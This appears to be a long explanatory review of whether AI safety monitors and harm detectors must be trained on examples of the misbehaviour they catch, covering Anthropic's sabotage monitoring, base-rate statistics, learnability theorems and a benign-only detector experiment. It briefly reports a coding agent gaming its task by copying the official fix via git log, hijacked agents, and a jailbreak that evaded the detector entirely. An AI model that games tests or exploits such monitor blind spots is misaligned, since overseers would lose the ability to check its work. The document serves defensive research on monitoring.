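# Do safety monitors and classifiers need to be trained on the misbehaviour they detect?

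## What it means for a detector to be exposed to misbehaviour

A safety detector is a program that gives a harm score to an item, such as a request typed into a chatbot or a command that an AI agent is about to run. When the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and either other software blocks the item or a person reviews it. Banks, email providers, antivirus companies and AI developers all depend on detectors. The standard way to build one is to collect many harmful and benign examples, label them, and train a model to tell them apart.

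Sometimes almost no harmful examples are available. The harm may be rare, or so new that nobody has recorded it, and some examples are illegal to hold or dangerous to write. A team that wants to catch an AI agent sabotaging its employer's software may never have seen this happen. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its attempt in a February 2026 risk report. A Claude model reviewed a share of the code edits and commands that Claude agents produced inside the company, and raised on the order of 10,000 flags a week. A second model discarded the common kinds of false alarm, and each week a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 transcripts. (By August the researcher's reading had grown to about 50 transcripts a week, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report.) Nobody found a real action that would have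 contributed significantly to the sabotage scenarios Anthropic had in mind. The company therefore tested the monitor on attacks that other models had generated, some of them supplied by outside researchers, and on five genuine transcripts that someone had altered by hand.

Whether that monitor was trained on the misbehaviour depends on what counts as training and what counts as the misbehaviour. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, count Anthropic's monitors among those that rely on a model's general ability to follow instructions, with no task-specific training. But the underlying model had learned from a vast amount of text, in which sabotage is a common subject.

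### Kinds of detector

A benign-only detector learns what ordinary items look like and flags whatever departs from them. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of card payments, where an abnormally expensive purchase sets off the bank's software. In the paper's notation, the detector estimates a density p⁺(x), which is high where normal data are common, and flags an item x when p⁺(x) ≤ τ for some small threshold τ. This rule uses no harmful examples, but the approach assumes that harm looks unusual, which limits what a detector can learn from harmless data.

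A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of both misbehaviour and acceptable behaviour. A spam filter is supervised if it trains on messages that users marked as junk and messages they kept.

A guard model is a supervised detector built from a language model. Llama Guard, a well-known example, was fine-tuned on several categories of harm at once to label a request or response as safe or unsafe.

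A probe is a much smaller detector that uses a language model's activations, the long list of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. A simple probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. A developer might fit one to separate harmful requests from harmless ones and run it alongside a chatbot with very little extra computation.

A prompted monitor is a general language model with instructions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines one example, AlignmentCheck, which monitors AI agents. A language model reads the user's request and a record of the agent's steps, then judges whether the newest step serves some purpose other than the user's. Martin and Roger write that prompting works where training data is scarce, but gives up some of the robustness and performance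 that fine-tuning can bring.

The names for types of detector overlap because some describe what a detector reads and others describe what it was trained on. For example, in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) train detectors only on benign data, using the same kind of activations that a supervised probe reads.

### Five kinds of exposure

The most obvious kind of exposure is training on labelled real examples, such as malware from infected machines or chat requests that moderators judged harmful. These contain details of the harm as it actually occurs. Training data can also include real examples without labels. Ruff and colleagues model the data as a mixture, (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the distribution of normal items, P⁻ is that of anomalies, and η is the share of the data made up of unnoticed anomalies. A benign-only detector fitted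 to a company's old logs may therefore have trained on a few past break-ins, which would make break-ins look slightly more normal to it.

Developers get synthetic or staged examples from a language model or from a red team, a group of people who play the attacker. Outlier exposure is a borderline case. Developers collect a large amount of material that differs from the normal data, such as random photographs from the internet, and train the detector to tell the two apart. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such methods from those that use only normal data. A detector built this way has been trained on abnormal data in general, but perhaps not on any examples of the harm it will face.

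A written description, such as a policy, rule or prompt, states what the misbehaviour is. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) point out in *Hodoscope* that rules and prompted judges check for failure modes that somebody has already identified. In their example, a coding agent ran a standard command, git log, to look up the official fix in a project's history, which amounts to copying the answer. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, classified this as routine investigation and identified the problem only after receiving a report of the exploit. The model had surely learned what git log does, but it lacked the information that using it here was cheating. Descriptions can also overlap with examples, since many prompts, including AlignmentCheck's, contain a few worked cases.

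The few harmful examples a team uses to set a detector's threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm, are easy to overlook, but they also expose it to misbehaviour. With benign data alone, a team can pick the score that 1% of benign items exceed. To aim for a given detection rate instead, it needs harmful examples. Abbasi and colleagues, for instance, set their main threshold so that it flags 80% of the harmful examples in the training data. Chen and colleagues test detectors that use only benign data, as well as versions that use 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of some unfamiliar benign data to rescale the scores in different regions. Even 1% of the unsafe data carries information about where the harm lies that no amount of harmless data contains.

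A language model is also exposed to misbehaviour in pretraining, when it learns from an enormous collection of writing. This includes news stories about fraud, security bulletins that analyse malware, posts by people who tricked a chatbot, and now research on how AI agents cheat. A prompted monitor with no task training therefore starts with a good deal of information about nearly every harm that has a name. Such a monitor is usually called "zero-shot", which means that the developer supplied no examples, though the model may have seen many in pretraining.

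Liznerski and colleagues raise this worry about images. They use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and score a test picture by whether "a photo of something" fits it better than a caption naming the normal class. This method needs no anomalous training examples, but they call the soundness of such experiments questionable because the pretraining pictures may include the same kinds of things as the test anomalies. In the method's defence, they cite a check by CLIP's developers, who removed overlapping data and saw little change on average. However, removing overlapping pictures is a much weaker step than removing every picture of a dog, which would be necessary for a detector of dogs among cats to count as unexposed.

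A detector can also be exposed in more unusual ways. A Llama model generated one of the two sets of transcripts that Abbasi and colleagues use, and one of their monitors is a model of the same family and size. They warn that this monitor may be familiar with writing like its own, and they base their main claims about it on the other set.

Guard models and probes inherit exposure from pretraining too, because both are built on a language model. So do benign-only detectors that read a language model's activations. Of the detectors described so far, only one fitted from scratch to carefully screened benign data, with its threshold also set on benign data, has had no exposure to the misbehaviour.

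### How new the test is

Suppose a team trains a supervised detector only on requests for phishing emails. The mildest test uses new items of a known kind, such as phishing requests from the same source that were not in the training set. A test of novel form presents the same harm in an unfamiliar way, such as in another language, in a cipher, or spread over ten innocent-looking messages. A test of novel category uses requests involving a different harm, such as making a poison.

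Ruff and colleagues make a similar distinction between low-level anomalies, such as a cut in a carpet or a typing error in a word, and semantic ones, such as a dog among cats. They note that a semantic anomaly can be very close to normal items in its raw features; a white cat may resemble a white dog more than it resembles other cats. In text, a novel category of harm can appear as a polite question in good English, while a familiar harm in a novel form may look bizarre. A detector that responds to surface strangeness could therefore catch the familiar harm but miss the novel category.

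The line between a new form of misbehaviour and a new category is partly a matter of choice. Abbasi and colleagues arrange their tests in order of growing novelty. They first hold back certain tasks, then a whole domain such as banking with all its software tools, and then switch to a different benchmark. They measure part of the change with "tool coverage", the share of tool calls in the test whose tool also appeared in training, which falls to zero when they hold out a domain. In every test the harm is an agent hijacked by instructions planted in what it reads, so in the terms used here only the form is novel. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model monitors, examines whether training on known, easily triggered misbehaviour helps with misbehaviour that is "previously unseen or more implicit", which covers both category and form. Martin and Roger train a model to judge whether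 a user wants help with a cyberattack, then ask it whether an AI agent did something dangerous, a domain they call "adjacent", which seems about right.

Many disputes about detectors come from confusing these things. One engineer might report that a monitor catches sabotage without being trained on it, meaning that nobody fine-tuned the monitor and that the sabotage was of a kind security textbooks describe. Another might reply that detectors fail on whatever was missing from their training data, thinking of a small supervised detector facing a new category. They may both be right, because they are talking about different cases.

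### Measuring a detector, and the trouble with rare harms

Recall is the share of harmful items that a detector flags, and the miss rate is the share it does not flag. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that it wrongly flags. Estimating the false positive rate requires only enough benign data, but estimating recall requires harmful examples, and a handful of them gives an imprecise estimate. A detector that catches five out of five could, at 95% confidence, have a true recall of only 55%.

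Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic is the curve that plots one against the other for every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Researchers like the AUROC because they can compare detectors without first agreeing on a threshold.

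If 100 of 1,000,000 transcripts are harmful, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign transcripts, which is 9,999 false alarms. Less than 1% of the flagged transcripts are harmful, and reviewing them all at three minutes each takes about 500 hours.

On paper the detector looks excellent. Judged on its alarms alone, its AUROC is 0.945, and if the scores of harmful and benign items follow bell curves of equal width, it is above 0.99. The AUROC compares one harmful item with one benign item at a time, so the fact that benign items outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to 1 never enters the calculation. It does enter precision, the share of alarms that are right. Abbasi and colleagues and *PreAct-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for monitors, both give the formula, in which π is the base rate, the share of all items that are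 harmful:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Here is the same detector at four base rates. Its AUROC is identical in every row.

| Share of transcripts that are harmful | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 47.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

The top row is for a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign items. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial moderation service, therefore cautions that precision on a balanced set is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will see in practice.

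*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of violent crime, uses the ratio of recall to false positive rate to work out how good a detector must be. For half of all alarms to be right, that ratio must reach (1 − π)/π, where π is the share of cases that are real. If one case in a hundred is real, the required ratio is 99. In the transcript example it is 9,999, and the detector's ratio is 90. For the detector to reach 9,999 at the same recall, its false positive rate would have to drop from one in a hundred to about one in 11,000.

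Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the argument about computer break-ins. He imagined a small site that logs 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even if a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 of the harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. He concluded that false alarms limit such a system more than missed attacks do, and expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all.

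Most of the area under the curve also lies at false positive rates too high for practical use, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform quite differently at the low rates a real system needs. For their stronger classifiers, Martin and Roger therefore use a modified area that counts only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. This is a better measure, but even a 0.1% false positive rate would produce 1,000 false alarms and 90 true ones in the example.

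The false positive rate also depends on what share of the benign transcripts are hard cases, such as security staff discussing malware for legitimate reasons. If these make up 2% of the benign transcripts and the detector flags 30% of them, they account for about 6,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. At a security firm where they make up 10%, the total would rise to about 34,000, even though the detector and its published AUROC are the same.

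A weak detector can still be useful as the first of several stages, as in Anthropic's arrangement. In the example, the alarms contain 90% of the harm in 1% of the transcripts. A second detector with the same error rates, making its mistakes independently, would leave 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, which one person could read in a day or so. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, though, since two detectors built from similar models and similar data will tend to raise false alarms about the same security staff.

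## What can be learned in theory from harmless data alone

The error rates in the transcript example were assumed. How good a real detector can be depends on how much harmful items differ from benign ones, and on how much of that difference a team can learn from the data it has. This section starts with the ideal case, a detector built with full knowledge of both kinds of item, and then removes the knowledge of harmful items.

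### The best possible detector

Let p₀(x) be the density of benign items at x, and p₁(x) the density of harmful ones. Suppose the team will accept a false positive rate of 1%. Choosing which values of x to flag is then like shopping on a budget. Flagging a small region around x costs an amount of false positives proportional to p₀(x), and buys an amount of recall proportional to p₁(x). To get the most recall, the team should buy the best value first. It should flag the items for which the likelihood ratio

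p₁(x) / p₀(x)

is largest, and stop when it has spent its 1%. Statisticians call this result the Neyman–Pearson lemma. No other rule with the same false positive rate has a higher recall.

Harmless data gives the team p₀ but no information about p₁, so the team has to assume a numerator for the ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x). People usually assume a constant, though they rarely state this. If p₁(x) = c everywhere, the ratio is c/p₀(x), which is large exactly where p₀(x) is small. The rule then becomes "flag x when p₀(x) ≤ τ", which is the benign-only rule from the previous section. Flagging whatever is unusual is therefore the best policy against harm that is spread evenly over all possible values of x.

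Ruff and colleagues point out that several well-known benign-only methods make this assumption implicitly, and that it rules out clusters of harm. Real harm does cluster, since criminals reuse what works. They add that a more informed guess about p₁ can do better if it reflects the real anomalies. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes the same equivalence in terms of classifiers. With enough data, a classifier trained to tell normal items from uniform random noise learns the same boundary as a density estimate. The paper also reports that this intuition does not seem to extend to deep networks used to detect anomalies in natural images.

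Nothing in the benign data supports the even-spread assumption over its rivals. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, note that there are infinitely many ways to label 95% of a bell curve as normal. One of them flags a thin slice at the centre, which would be the right choice against fraudsters who imitate the average customer too exactly.

### One feature and three harms

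Suppose a detector for AI agents measures only the rate at which an agent issues commands. Its developers rescale this rate so that benign sessions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Three kinds of misbehaviour have the same spread but different means. In harm A, the agent copies data in a hurry, and the mean is 3. In harm B, it works very slowly to avoid attention, and the mean is −3. Harm C barely changes the pace, and its mean is 1.

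With a 1% false positive rate, the benign-only rule flags the most extreme 0.5% of harmless cases at each end of the curve. A rule trained on harm A uses the likelihood ratio, which here is e^(3x − 4.5). This ratio rises with x, so the rule flags only the right end, which contains the top 1% of harmless cases.

| Rule | Recall on A | Recall on B | Recall on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign-only: flag x above 2.576 or below −2.576 | 66% | 66% | 6% |
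| Trained on A: flag x above 2.326 | 75% | almost 0% | 9% |

Training the detector on examples of harm A raises its recall on A by nine percentage points, but it then catches only about one in 20 million cases of harm B. A detector built without knowledge of either harm would have caught two thirds of the cases of each.

If the team trains on equal numbers of A and B, the ratio is proportional to e^(3x) + e^(−3x), which grows with distance from zero in either direction, so the resulting rule is identical to the benign-only one. The default guess about harm happens to be good here, and knowing the full mixture would not improve on it.

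The team can also detect some of B with little loss of recall on A. If it sets its thresholds to flag 0.9% of harmless items on the right and 0.1% on the left, recall on A falls only from 75% to 74%, while recall on B rises from zero to 46%. This suggests reserving a small share of false positives for strange items of unknown kinds, even when the team relies mainly on a supervised detector.

The likelihood ratio for harm C, e^(x − 0.5), also rises with x, so the rule trained on A is already the best possible rule for C. More labelled examples of C would not raise its 9% detection rate. That would require a new feature on which C differs more from harmless data.

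Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found something like the A and B pattern with photographs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the "anything else" class, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In some experiments described in the next section, training on labelled anomalies also made detectors worse at finding other anomalies.

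### Why a perfect model of harmless data is not enough

One might hope that the trouble comes from crude estimates of p₀, and that a better model of harmless data would fix it. Le Lan and Dinh show that it would not, because density depends on the units of measurement. If f is a smooth, reversible change of scale, the new density is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

so stretching the scale around a point lowers its density, though the item itself has not changed. In the example, the team could replace each agent's command rate with its percentile among benign sessions. The new number contains exactly the same information, but benign sessions are now spread evenly from 0 to 100. Every value is equally dense, and a low-density rule has nothing to flag. The likelihood ratio does not have this problem, because the change of scale divides p₀ and p₁ by the same factor.

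Le Lan and Dinh also built an image of near-black pixels with about one white pixel in a thousand. A detector given the exact distribution ignores the white pixels, which a person would call the anomalies, and flags a particular shade of dark grey. It misses the white pixels because their values all lie within a tiny range while the dark values are spread over a larger one, and the numbers are chosen so that both have the same density.

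Li and colleagues give a one-feature example in which the correct model of the benign data is not the best one for detection. Benign items follow a normal(0,1) distribution and the items to be detected follow a normal(2,1). A model centred on 0 fits the benign data perfectly, and ranking items by how improbable they are under it gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it describe the benign data very badly, but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because items further to the right are now always less probable under the model, which ranks them in the same order as the likelihood ratio. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in features from an image network, where detection improved steadily as they made their model of the normal data worse. However, a team with only benign data would not know which way to move the centre.

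### When more harmless data helps

Suppose the team can collect as much benign data as it likes. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when its detector will approach the best achievable. Out-of-distribution detection means spotting items that come from a different source than the training data, and harm is one such source. In their setting a learner faces a whole family of possible pairs, each made up of a benign and a harmful distribution, but gets samples only from the benign half of the pair. They measure a detector h by its risk, where π is again the share of items that are harmful:

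R_π(h) = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × miss rate

The problem is learnable if some algorithm's average risk approaches the lowest possible for its class of detectors as the benign sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the family. When π is unknown, Fang and colleagues prove that this requires

min R_π = (1 − π) × min(false positive rate) + π × min(miss rate)

for every π from 0 up to 1, with each minimum taken separately over the class of detectors. (Strictly, these are infima, values that detectors can approach without reaching.) In words, a single detector must do as well on benign items as the best specialist in benign items, and as well on harm as the best specialist in harm. The specialists are trivial, though. A detector that never raises an alarm has no false positives, and one that always does has no misses. If the class contains both, the right-hand side is zero,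 and the condition demands a detector that makes essentially no mistakes.

When benign and harmful sessions overlap, a learner cannot determine the best threshold from benign data alone. In the example, benign sessions overlap with harm A, so every threshold produces some errors. If half of all sessions involve harm A, the best threshold is 1.5, with a risk of 6.7%. If 1% do, the best threshold is about 3.03. The benign data looks the same in both cases, so a learner could not choose between the two thresholds even if it knew the exact shape of both distributions. Since an unrestricted family of distributions includes overlapping pairs, Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can learn that family with any non-trivial class of detectors.

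This is less of a problem in practice, because teams usually fix a false positive rate instead of minimising risk at an unknown base rate. But Fang and colleagues prove a parallel result for the AUROC, which ignores the base rate, so learnability still fails in general under that measure. Harms A and B show why. The best ranking for A has an AUROC of 0.983 on A and 0.017 on B, the best ranking for B has the reverse, and the same benign data is compatible with either.

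Fang and colleagues then assume that harmful and benign items never overlap. Detection can still be unlearnable, even with a class of detectors simple enough to be learned from labelled examples of both kinds. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens this result by allowing any detector and relaxing the definition of success from uniform to non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that suffices for every pair in the family, whereas non-uniform learnability lets the necessary amount of data vary from pair to pair, with no common limit.

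Even the relaxed version fails. In the proof, benign values fill the interval from 0 to 1 except for one narrow gap, and the harm is a single value inside that gap. Any finite sample also leaves gaps throughout the interval, so a detector must either accept values in the gaps and miss the harm, or reject them and flag many benign items. For some choice of gap and harmful value, the average risk is at least π(1 − π), where π is the share of items that are harmful. If a tenth of items are harmful, this is 9%, hardly better than the 10% risk of never raising an alarm.

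### The no-free-lunch theorem

Garov and Chaudhuri's no-free-lunch theorem covers families in which benign and harmful items can divide up arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. Imagine a mail server with 3,000 possible senders, of whom 2,000 are honest and 1,000 are fraudulent, and whose names carry no clue. The team sees 1,000 honest messages. At least 2,000 senders remain unseen, and they include every fraudster and at least half of the honest senders. If the detector accepts unseen senders, it misses all the fraud. If it flags them, it blocks at least half of the honest mail. A team with more data just faces a bigger server. So no learner with a fixed sample size can guarantee an average risk below

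min{π, (1 − π)/2}

For any π up to a third, the floor is π. A detector that never raises an alarm achieves this without any data, so in the worst case benign examples do not help detect a rare harm.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about false statements by language models. The detector in the theorem is given an endless list of true statements and must eventually decide, correctly and permanently, whether a model ever produces a false one. This is impossible for most collections of possible truths, but becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector is given both true and false statements, labelled as such.

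Karbasi and colleagues present this result as support for expert labels, but it is a weaker argument for harmful examples than it sounds. In the labelled version, the list eventually includes every possible statement with its correct label. The theorem therefore does not show that a modest set of labelled falsehoods would help a detector catch kinds of falsehood missing from that set.

### Assumptions that restore learning

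All these results depend on allowing harm to take almost any form. Garov and Chaudhuri work out what happens when the learner can assume more. Every row below assumes that benign and harmful items do not overlap.

| Further assumption | Learnable if the amount of data may vary? | One sample size for all cases? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known width separates harmful from benign items | Yes | Yes, if the benign region has a known maximum size |
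| The benign density, or the harmful one, cannot change abruptly | Yes | Yes, if the benign region has a known maximum size |
| The benign region is convex (no dents or holes) | No, with two or more features | No |
| The benign region is convex and the benign data has a density | Yes | No |

A gap between benign and harmful items lets a detector learn from benign examples alone. If nothing harmful lies within a distance τ of any benign item, the detector can accept whatever is within τ of a benign example and flag the rest. It never misses any harm, and its false positives shrink as the examples cover more of the benign region. Smoothness has a similar effect, because a smooth density of benign data must fall gradually to zero before the harmful region begins.

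The proof for the gap divides the benign region into small cells and requires enough data for examples to land in nearly all the cells that matter. If the benign region is ten times as wide as the gap, the bound on the number of cells is 20 with one feature, 800 with two, and about 10¹⁸ with ten. These are upper limits, and real data usually occupies a small part of the available space. But a language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so the guarantee alone doesn't show that a practical amount of data would be enough.

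Fang and colleagues find other cases where harmless data is enough. For example, if there are finitely many possible items and the class of detectors is rich enough, a learner can memorise the benign items and flag everything else. Text of limited length technically meets the finiteness condition, but no team will collect every harmless paragraph. Fang and colleagues leave open when detection is feasible for harm that closely resembles benign data. Garov and Chaudhuri's smoothness result answers part of that question, since it doesn't require a fixed gap between benign and harmful data.

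### What the theorems mean for real detectors

The theorems cover the worst case, in which an opponent picks the pair of distributions that is hardest for the learner. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because ordinary data is easier than that. This seems right for detecting machine failures, but it is less reassuring for malware or fraud, where a real opponent looks for harmful behaviour that the detector will accept.

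The other large difference is in the features. The senders' names in the mail server example are meaningless, whereas a pretrained network tends to place similar things close together. Harmful and benign requests are unlikely to be separated by a gap in the raw characters of a message, but they might be in a language model's activations, where a request for poison and a request for a recipe could lie far apart. Garov and Chaudhuri note that many practical methods rely on this kind of separation. A benign-only detector that succeeds on such features does not contradict the theorems, because it relies on a useful assumption about harm that came from pretraining instead of labelled examples.

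How much pretraining helps depends on what the network learned to distinguish. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether dogs looked unusual in its features. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because nothing in its training had required the network to tell cats from dogs. Larger networks with broader training do better. But some outliers in a hard test were indistinguishable from normal images even in the features of the largest network they tested, which was pretrained on an internet-scale collection of images. A simple classifier trained on the features of both kinds of image still fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC.

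Even when the features separate harmful sessions from benign ones, benign data alone can't be used to identify which features matter. Suppose the agent monitor reads ten independent features and harm A changes only one of them. The benign-only rule flags sessions far from the centre in any direction, so random variation in the other nine features hides much of the signal. Its recall on A falls from 66% to 26%, and to about 5% with 100 features. A rule that used only the relevant feature would still catch 75%. Li and colleagues measured this loss by using the outliers themselves to choose the most useful directions, which improved a standard distance-based detector by over ten percentage points on average. Directions chosen for one set of outliers made the detector worse on other sets.

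## Experiments with detectors trained only on harmless data

The examples with ten and 100 features in the previous section suggest that a detector trained only on harmless data would lose much of the signal if it read all of a language model's activations, and so might not work at all. Chen and colleagues at ETH Zürich tested the approach on six models. Their method relies on a pattern they call local sparsity, in which any one text involves only a few of the concepts a model can represent, and similar texts involve mostly the same few.

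### How the local-sparsity detector works

The detector reads the activations at the last token of the model's response, so it scores the request and the response together.

1. A small network called a sparse autoencoder converts each activation into 16,384 features and tries to rebuild the original from them. Its training penalises active features, so it learns to describe a text with very few, around 100 in some of the models. Chen and colleagues train it only on safe text.
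2. A standard clustering method, K-means, sorts the safe examples into 50 to 200 groups with similar features. The centre of a group is the average of its members.
3. The program counts how often each feature is active across all the safe examples and keeps the most frequent ones, between 25 and 400 depending on the model. This list is the mask.
4. For a new text, the detector finds the nearest centre μ and adds up the differences between the text's features z and that centre, counting only features in the mask:

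s(x) = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|, summed over the features j in the mask

Suppose the mask has three features, with values 2, 0 and 1 at the nearest centre. A text with values 2, 3 and 0 gets a score of 0 + 3 + 1 = 4.

A more elaborate version learns a separate mask for each group and scores a text by how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the text's activation. On four of the six models, this version also adjusts the autoencoder slightly for each group.

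In these experiments, harmful text mostly activated the same features as safe text, but at different strengths. In the median group, at least 94% of the masked features typical of either safe or unsafe text were typical of both. This overlap is partly a result of the design, since a feature active only in discussions of nerve gas would be too rare in safe text to enter the mask.

### How well it detected harm

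The safe data contained about 206,000 examples per model, with 80% used for fitting and 20% for testing. It included maths problems, programming tasks, exam questions and general instructions. The unsafe data contained about 314,000 examples per model from three collections: BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (hateful language) and HarmBench (harmful requests, most of them disguised by one of several attack methods).

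Chen and colleagues compared their two versions with five older benign-only methods and a supervised probe. The table gives the best benign-only result for each model, whichever method produced it, averaged over the three unsafe collections. Recall is measured at a 5% false positive rate.

| Model | AUROC, best benign-only | AUROC, supervised probe | Recall, best benign-only | Recall, supervised probe |
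|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.794 | 0.982 | 35.9% | 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 69.4% | 96.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937 | 0.972 | 45.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.942 | 0.993 | 63.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.925 | 0.990 | 72.5% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.904 | 0.983 | 64.2% | 94.2% |

The AUROCs look fairly close on the five larger models, but at a fixed threshold the benign-only detectors miss about 37% of harmful cases on average, compared with about 6% for the probe. The table also overstates how well the benign-only detectors would do in practice, because it uses the best method for each model, which nobody could have known in advance. The simpler local-sparsity detector alone had recall between 26% and 68% on these models.

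A 5% false positive rate is also very high. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 transcripts with 100 harmful ones, the best benign-only detector for LLaMA3 would flag about 46 of the harmful transcripts, along with about 50,000 harmless ones.

The new method was only slightly better than much older ones. Its two local-sparsity versions had average AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909 over the five larger models, compared with 0.893 for a single multidimensional bell curve fitted to the raw activations and 0.903 for a mixture of bell curves. Chen and colleagues suggest that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, whether or not its designers intended it to. It seems at least as likely that these methods succeed mainly because the pretrained model's activations already separate harmful text somewhat from harmless text.

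No benign-only method reached an AUROC of 0.80 on the smallest model, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality of a model's representation limits this kind of detection. But the supervised probe reached 0.982 on the same model, so its representation did contain the information that separates harmful from safe text. Harmless data alone was not enough to identify which features carried that information.

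These results don't show which approach would do better on a novel category of harm. The probe was trained with labels for the kinds of unsafe data used in the test, so this was the easiest kind of test for it. To compare the two on novel harm, one would have to train the probe on, say, requests for harmful content and test it on hateful language. Chen and colleagues describe the gap in AUROC as what a detector loses by not assuming that the harm is known in advance. That is reasonable, but their experiment doesn't measure what a team gains in return.

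### How much the detector had already seen

Some information about harm reached the benign-only detectors indirectly. The safe data included the harmless portions of BeaverTails and ToxiGen, which somebody had to separate from the harmful portions. It also included conversations in which the models correctly refused real attacks from HarmBench. A company could collect similar data from its own logs, but it would need some way to recognise the attacks and refusals.

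A bigger problem is that Chen and colleagues selected each method's settings by AUROC, which cannot be calculated without harmful examples, even though they write that they use no unsafe labels at any point. The settings mattered a great deal on some models. On Ministral, the simpler detector had an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 groups but about 0.77 with 25, 100, 200 or 500, and Chen and colleagues have no explanation for this. Increasing the mask from 50 features to 200 raised AUROC from 0.378 to 0.915 on Qwen3 but lowered it from 0.820 to 0.549 on Gemma. A team with only harmless data could not tell whether a change of settings had made its detector better or worse.

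Chen and colleagues say they did not tune the choice of layer in this way. A later check found that performance varied widely between layers, so the result of an untuned choice depends heavily on luck. On LLaMA3, the layer they chose, the 25th, had an AUROC of 0.956 against the HarmBench attacks, while the 24th had 0.799. On Gemma, their chosen layer had 0.828, while a much earlier layer would have had 0.963.

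Chen and colleagues also tried a separate jailbreak attack, which searches for a string of text that makes the model comply with a harmful request. It succeeded on 49 of 50 requests to LLaMA3 and 47 of 50 to Qwen2, and the detector flagged none of them. The attack targeted only the model's tendency to refuse, so deliberate evasion of the detector cannot explain the failure. They therefore claim only that their detector catches new harmful inputs that nobody has adapted to get past a defence, and they advise against using such detectors on their own.

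### False alarms from unfamiliar harmless text

Harmless text can be unusual too. To see how much this matters, Chen and colleagues added about 54,000 harmless items from two collections absent from the training data. One is HellaSwag, a set of exercises in choosing a sensible ending for a short passage. The other contains ordinary conversations in which people ask an AI assistant for help.

The simpler detector's AUROC on this mixture ranged from 0.265 to 0.750. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, meaning the detector rated harmless items as more suspicious than harmful ones more often than not. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text, it flagged 12% of the new harmless text on GPT-oss, 83% on Qwen3 and 92% on Qwen2. The more elaborate version was no more robust, with AUROCs between about 0.31 and 0.48.

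At the rates for Qwen3, one million harmless transcripts would produce about 128,000 false alarms instead of 50,000 if 10% of them were of an unfamiliar kind. Any live product that relied on novelty scores would risk a similar increase when it gained new kinds of customer. Operators might then raise the threshold to reduce the alarms, as Chen and colleagues warn, and miss more real harm.

Their remedy is to rescale the scores with a small number of labelled examples. Each group c gets its own two numbers, a and b, and the new score is

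g(x) = a_c × s(x) + b_c

Logistic regression chooses a and b for each group so that g(x) is high for the group's labelled harmful items and low for its labelled harmless ones. In groups with few labelled items, a and b stay close to the values fitted on all the groups together. The labelled sample contained half of the held-out familiar harmless data, plus the 1% samples of unsafe data and of unfamiliar harmless data mentioned earlier.

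The two local-sparsity detectors' AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.990, about as good as the supervised probe's 0.953 to 0.981 on the same test. The simpler detector now flagged at most 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless text.

This works because the different kinds of text fall into different groups. On every model, half of all the unsafe items fell into two to nine groups, and half of the unfamiliar harmless items fell into one to three other groups. One group on LLaMA3 held 60,372 unsafe items and 510 safe ones. With a few labels, the detector can learn to treat membership of that group as strong evidence of harm, and the distance to the centre then hardly matters. This makes it a supervised detector whose features were learned from harmless data.

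One per cent here means roughly 3,100 harmful items, far more than a team looking for sabotage by AI agents is likely to have. With about ten labelled items of each kind, the simpler detector's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.89, still a clear improvement on the uncalibrated version.

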